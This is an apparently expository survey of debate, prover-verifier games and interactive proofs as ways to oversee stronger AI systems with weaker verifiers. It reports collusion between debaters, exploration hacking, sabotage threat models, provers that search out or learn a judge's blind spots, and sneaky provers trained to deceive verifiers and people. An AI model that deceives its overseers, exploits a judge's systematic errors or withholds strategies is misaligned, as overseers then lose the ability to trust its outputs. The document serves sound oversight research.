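Debate assumes that the side arguing for the truth can win and tries to. Irving and colleagues tested whether it can win, using handwritten digits. Two agents, each arguing for a different answer, chose the six pixels that a classifier saw. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, so lying was harder than telling the truth in this game. That may not hold for questions about law or research, or when one side is much more capable than the other. Using two copies of one model makes the sides equally capable, but it makes the following two failures more likely.

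Competing provers can break soundness by colluding. If Bob deliberately names a harmless clause, the verifier accepts a ruinous contract every time, so repeating the debate doesn't help. Isolated cooperating provers don't pose this problem, because soundness holds whatever strategy they agree on in advance.

The provers may also make the same error. Suppose each is wrong about 5% of yes-or-no questions. Both are wrong about the same question only 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if they are copies that make the same errors. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so the verifier has no disagreement to investigate. Hirahara's selector fails in the same way, because it outputs any answer on which the oracles agree.

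Defenders of debate reply that collusion is unstable. Whenever Bob lets a false claim pass, he gives up a reward, and training strengthens whatever earns rewards. But training can only reinforce a refutation that Bob tries at least occasionally. It would not correct a model that deliberately never tries certain winning moves, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works for about twelve hours in an offline data centre and sends back a paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The sketch argues that training reaches an equilibrium of the debate game, that the agent is mostly right in that equilibrium, that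 this stays true during use, and that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. It depends on these assumptions:

- There is evidence that the models aren't holding back strategies that would earn much more reward. Nobody knows how to get this evidence reliably. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls.
- The protocol doesn't reward obfuscated arguments.
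- The arguments are stable. The sketch hoped that later protocols might do without this, but the lower bound of Li and colleagues leaves little room for that while human judgement remains an oracle.
- Human verdicts, and the models that simulate them during training, have no large systematic errors. Random errors should average out.
- The stakes are low, so that harm requires many bad actions, and training continues while the agent is in use.

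Buhl and colleagues accept a paper only if it passes several debates in a row. This protects against chance, but an error that both debaters and the judge share would pass every time. They point out that Alice could give a term one meaning in one subclaim and another elsewhere. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate can't. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts. They suggest, among other things, letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

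## Verifiers that are trained or human

A short proof shows that Freivalds' check misses a wrong matrix product with probability at most 1/2, for every pair of matrices and every prover. No such proof exists for a neural network that scores arguments or a person who reads them. Researchers can only collect arguments, some of them false, and measure the verifier's average error rate over the questions and provers in that collection.

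A verifier's average accuracy can change with the prover. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 92% of the proofs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 81% of its own. Gemini correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's. These figures don't show how well either model would judge proofs from a prover trained to mislead it.

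An average can also hide systematic mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that language models used as judges agree well with people overall, yet favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A judge that is right 95% of the time may be wrong every time about one kind of argument, and a prover that discovers this can keep using that kind of argument.

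### Searching for an argument the judge accepts

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one false argument in 1,000, and a prover can try 1,000 independent ones. The judge rejects all of them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the prover has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. With 4,603 attempts, that chance reaches 99%.

To keep a prover with 1,000 attempts below a 1% chance of getting a false argument accepted, the judge may accept at most about one false argument in 100,000. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 false test arguments, all rejected. For a prover with a million attempts, the test would need about 300 million. The test arguments must also resemble those the prover will send, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

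The same arithmetic applies to a proved check with a soundness error of 1/1,000 if the prover may submit 1,000 proofs. But the verifier sees each failed submission and can stop after the first. It can also run the check twice with fresh randomness, which reduces the error to one in a million. Neither defence works for a judge that always gives the same argument the same score, because repeating the check adds nothing and a prover with a copy of the judge can search in private and submit only an argument the judge accepts.

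In practice, a prover's attempts are rarely independent. A thousand versions of one bad argument may all fail for the same reason, while a prover that learns from the judge's scores can improve with every attempt. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward, trains a prover this way when the reward is the judge's score.

### Random self-reduction

For some problems, a verifier can safely use an unreliable judge even if the prover knows exactly where the judge errs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described a method for doing this in 1990.

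Suppose the judge is a program that should multiply a number by 7 modulo 101. It makes one mistake: for the input 5 it returns 0 instead of 35. A prover that knows this will try to make the verifier's decision depend on the value at 5. The verifier protects itself as follows:

1. It draws a random number r from 0 to 100, say 60.
2. It asks the program for the values at 5 + r and at r. For 65 the program returns 51, and for 60 it returns 16.
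3. It subtracts the second value from the first and gets 35, the right answer.

The method fails only when r is 0 or 5, the two values for which the verifier queries the bad input. The prover could previously trigger the mistake every time, but the mistake now occurs with probability 2/101.

If a program of this kind is wrong on 1% of its inputs, it answers both queries correctly with probability at least 98%, whatever value the verifier needs. Each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any input, so the prover cannot steer it towards inputs the program gets wrong. Repeating the procedure eleven times and taking the majority answer reduces the probability of error to below one in 30 million.

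A random self-reduction is a procedure like this one. It computes the answer to any question from the answers to random questions, each spread evenly over all questions of that size. Matrix multiplication modulo a prime has one, because for random matrices R and S

AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS,

and each of the four products involves a completely random pair of matrices. The permanent has one too. For a 20 × 20 matrix A, the verifier picks a random matrix R and asks for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + 21R, modulo a prime larger than 21. These values lie on a polynomial of degree 20, whose value at 0 is the permanent of A. If the program is wrong on 1% of matrices, all 21 answers are right with probability at least 79%.

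The verifier must also check that errors are rare. If the function is multiplication by a constant, the verifier can test whether the values at random inputs x and y add up to the value at x + y. Verifiers for probabilistically checkable proofs run the same test on the tables in those proofs.

The hardest problems in NP probably have no random self-reduction of this sort. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level if any of these problems had one in which the verifier chooses all its questions at once. Human judgement has no known algebraic structure either, so nobody can work out whether a particular contract clause is acceptable from verdicts on random clauses. A verifier can reword an argument at random before showing it to a judge, but this helps only if the judge's mistakes depend on the wording.

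### Program checking

Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed in 1989 to check a program's answers one at a time. A program checker receives a question and a program that may be wrong, and can ask the program further questions of the same type. If the program is right on all questions, the checker accepts its answer. If the answer to the given question is wrong, the checker reports a fault with high probability.

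A checker can test a program's answer to whether two networks differ only in their labels. If the program answers yes, the checker uses it to find a relabelling point by point, then confirms that the relabelling works. If the program answers no, the checker runs the interactive proof with secretly shuffled networks, using the program as the prover to decide whether each shuffled network matches the first one.

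The program being checked could be a neural network that nobody understands, since the guarantee applies to each answer, not to an average. But the program can only answer questions of one type, so the honest prover has less freedom than in an interactive proof. Checkers exist for permanents and for the hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP. Nobody knows whether satisfiability has a checker, because nobody knows how to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable using only a program that decides satisfiability.

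### Why the verifier must move first

When no one can write down a suitable check, researchers can try to train a verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, against each other. The verifier is rewarded for answering yes-or-no questions correctly. The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. This gives the prover an incentive to help the verifier when the correct answer is yes and to mislead it when the correct answer is no.

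The outcome depends on which network fixes its strategy first. In the smallest example, the prover receives a bit and the verifier must guess it from the prover's message. The prover can send the true bit or a blank symbol, but not the wrong bit. Its goal is to make the verifier guess 1 every time.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to guessing 1 only when it receives a 1. The prover's best response is to send a 1 whenever it can, so the verifier is always right.

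If the prover moves first and sends a 1 whenever it can, the verifier learns that any other message means 0. If the prover always sends blanks instead, the verifier can only guess. The verifier says 1 about half the time in both cases, but the prover's training loss is much higher for a confident 0 than for an uncertain guess. An informative prover facing a verifier that is 99% sure each time has an average loss of about 2.3, compared with 0.69 for a prover that sends blanks. The prover therefore learns to send nothing useful, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone.

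The verifier also has to choose its strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise its best strategy may be a constant rule such as "say yes", which is right for that question but checks nothing. If both networks choose at the same time, before the question is known, they can get stuck with a prover that sends noise and a verifier that ignores it, because neither gains by changing alone. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders and found that reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound procedure in only two. In both, the verifier chooses before the prover and before the question is known.

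This order is compatible with the rule that a prover must commit to its answers before it learns the coin tosses, because the verifier reveals only how it will check, not yet how the coins will land.

In a larger test, the networks had to find the colour of a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image of red and blue pixels. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover's message indicated where to look. A verifier can score well in such training by recognizing its prover's habits, without checking its claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and either gave the prover much more training or optimized the messages directly. On a scale where 1 means that no false claim gets through, the verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 in both tests.

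### When an equilibrium is a valid proof system

In a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier chooses its best strategy assuming the prover will respond as well as it can. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, asked when such an equilibrium is a valid proof system. They call a system valid if its worst-case probability of rejecting a true claim and its worst-case probability of accepting a false one add up to less than 1.

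They found that Anil and colleagues' result depends on narrow assumptions about the strategies, such as that the prover always sends the same message for the same question. Without these assumptions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

One problem is that training a verifier to minimize its average error can select an unsound strategy. Suppose a verifier has only two strategies. The first errs with probability 1/3 on every question, which is valid because the two error probabilities add up to 2/3. The second makes no errors on 99% of questions, but on the remaining 1% a prover can always get it to accept a false claim. The second strategy is therefore unsound, but training selects it because its average error is only 1%.

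Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define a game in which the verifier's loss is its error on the worst true claim plus its error on the worst false claim. In the example, this loss is 2/3 for the valid strategy and 1 for the unsound one. The game lets the two parties exchange several messages. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-led equilibrium of this game.

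Training a network to reach such an equilibrium is hard. Nobody can compute the worst case over all questions from a finite sample, though the sample may approximate it well if the problem is regular enough. A third network could search for the hardest questions instead. The prover must also adapt faster than the verifier during training, and even then known methods find only strategies that no small change would improve.

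Their main experiment used 2024 language models and none of these more advanced methods. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, which changed a median of seven characters. The two most successful protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, an improved training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of the gain probably came from comparing the protocols with a weak baseline.

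### The price of a checkable solution

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested the idea on school mathematics with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They wanted solutions that people could check quickly. Each round of training had two phases:

1. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
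2. A much larger prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.

The next verifier was trained on the sneaky solutions, so the prover had to find new ways to deceive it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover got 36 by miscalculating 5 × 9. By the third round, all its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and got 75.

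People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on those from less optimized models. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of a prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained for correctness alone.

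To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive them. When the verifier's initial training had used a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps, except against the verifier from the first round. When it had used a thousandth as much, two of the three kinds of attack kept working for several rounds. These results measure how long particular searches for a successful attack took, and a longer or better search might still succeed.

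Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because such a similar prover could more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that they had chosen poor settings for these cases.

The training also produced a prover that was better at deceiving people. In a pilot study with design flaws, human judges became less accurate on the sneaky solutions over successive rounds. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that any such game trains a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one, and that the model may then be able to mislead people too.

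### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee suspected the loss of accuracy came from having one model both solve a problem and explain the solution. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

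They tested this on 1,024 mathematics problems, with a version of Llama 2 as solver and translator and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the explanations barely reduced accuracy. The ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee report only that the translations became shorter and more structured over the two rounds of training, and they did not ask people to check them.

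A faithful translator also rewrites wrong answers, which made up 43% of the solver's output. The reward therefore favours high-scoring translations when the solver is right and discourages them when it is wrong. Whether the verifier can rely on the result still depends on how well it resists provers that were not part of the training.

### Training only the prover

People can avoid this dependence by writing the verifier by hand, proving it sound and training only the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call the trained prover a self-proving model in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model gives an answer, then responds to the verifier's questions about that answer.

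The verifier's soundness holds for every question, wrong answer and prover, but the model's success is an average over questions drawn from a given source. A β-self-proving model convinces the verifier with probability at least β on such questions. If the verifier's soundness error is s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers must be correct. For β = 90% and s = 2^-20, this bound is almost exactly 90%.

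Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. For example, the proof that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 can be the single equation 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks the subtraction and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide their difference, 53, so none can be larger.

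The model can learn by imitating successful conversations between an honest prover and the verifier, or by earning a reward whenever the verifier accepts. Rewarding acceptance would be risky with a trained judge, because it rewards the model for finding the judge's mistakes. If the verifier's soundness has been proved, more training can help the model get true answers accepted more often, but the probability that a false answer is accepted cannot exceed the soundness error s.

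Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, tested how well general-purpose language models play the honest prover. The models could use tools and write programs. The tests comprised 100 cases:

- In 36 cases, the model had to find a witness and send it in a single message.
- In 40 cases, it had to carry out a conversation of several rounds.
- In 24 cases, it had to satisfy an existing verification tool, such as Lean.

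The soundness error was at most 2^-23. A prover with 1,000 separate attempts at a false claim would therefore have at most about a 0.012% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% against the judge that errs once in 1,000.

GPT-5.6-Sol passed an average of 62 cases, and the weaker GPT-5.6-Terra passed 41.3. In the multi-round conversations, Sol passed 21 of the 40 cases and Terra passed 9.3. These rates partly reflect Shu and colleagues' decision to keep only cases that Sol could prove when given the solution method and that at least one weaker model failed.

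Many failures had little to do with the mathematics. Sol made errors in following the protocol or using tools in 17.5% of its conversations, and Terra did in 45%. In eight cases for Sol and seven for Terra, the model found the right method but still failed. When a model that wasn't trained on the protocol formats a message incorrectly, this reduces completeness but doesn't affect soundness.

### When the verifier knows too little

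Many questions have no proved verifier, so in *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have one language model question another without training either. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier can accept, reject or challenge one of these claims, for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has not changed it.

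They used two sets of expert questions. GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry, while Humanity's Last Exam is harder and covers many more subjects.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Share accepted | Correct if accepted | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
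| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right. On the harder questions, Sonnet 4.6 was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Haiku 4.5 was worse than chance. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku challenged claims it knew a little about and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Even the strongest pair did worse than chance on the engineering questions, though there were only 25 of them.

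A verifier can find some mistakes without knowing the subject, such as a step that does not follow from the one before, but it needs knowledge of the subject to notice that the prover started from a false premise. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that when the answers a verifier accepts are little or no more accurate than other answers, users can take this as a sign that the verifier doesn't know enough to judge them. But measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, so users would first have to test the verifier on similar questions with known answers.

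On GPQA Diamond, a simpler method was more accurate than the dialogue with Haiku but used more model calls. Sonnet 4.6 answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The dialogue needed only about three model calls per question. It also caught some mistakes that the simpler method missed, withholding 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples had agreed.

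All these figures depend on the prover defending the answer it considers best. Sedoc and colleagues state that a prover could defeat the method by planning its arguments around the verifier's weaknesses.

### People who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues show how a person who makes mistakes can still give a guarantee against every prover. The person carries out a series of small checks, accepts the claim after a fixed amount of evidence and rejects it if any check fails. The method requires limits, known in advance, on how often a correctly executed check can pass a false claim and how often the person executes a check wrongly. If both limits hold after every possible dialogue, they also limit the probability of accepting a false claim.

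Suppose a person performs Freivalds' check by hand and makes a mistake 5% of the time, either missing a difference or seeing one that isn't there. A wrong product then passes one check with probability at most 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.525, and eight checks with probability below 0.6%. But a correct product passes all eight checks only 66% of the time, and twenty checks only 36% of the time. With a 1% error rate, a correct product would pass eight checks 92% of the time.

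A person must therefore do enough checks to catch false claims, but not so many that true ones fail. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which several small checks achieve both goals while one large check with the same total effort does not. But dividing the work does not always help. In 2020 experiments they cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

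Help from a model can make individual checks easier, and the critiques that Saunders and colleagues tested also helped people find flaws in deliberately misleading summaries. But finding more flaws in a sample of summaries does not limit the errors a new prover could provoke, and the theorem needs that limit. Zhang and colleagues leave the limits to be justified for each application, and they tested their protocol only with language models in place of a person.

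If a stronger model replaces the prover, only the systems with a yes in the third column of this table keep their guarantee without new measurements:

| Work | Verifier | Sound against every prover? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Small neural network | No | Resistance to retrained provers and optimized messages (1.0 and 0.99) |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | GPT-4o-mini | Only at an equilibrium of the worst-case game | Accuracy in finding bugs (up around 11%) |
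| Kirchner and colleagues | Small GPT-4-family model, then people | No | Accuracy, ease of human checking, training steps until an attack worked |
| Kim and Lee | Qwen2-1.5B | No | Correct answers with and without translation (56.9% and 57.0%) |
| Amit and colleagues | Proved algorithm | Yes | How often a model proved its greatest common divisors |
| Shu and colleagues | Fixed formal verifiers | Yes, with error at most 2^-23 | Cases proved by language models (62 of 100 for GPT-5.6-Sol) |
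| Sedoc and colleagues | Untrained language-model judge | No | Accuracy of accepted answers (15.2% to 97.6% in the pairs above) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Person with limited error rates | Yes, if the limits hold for every prover | Simulations without people |
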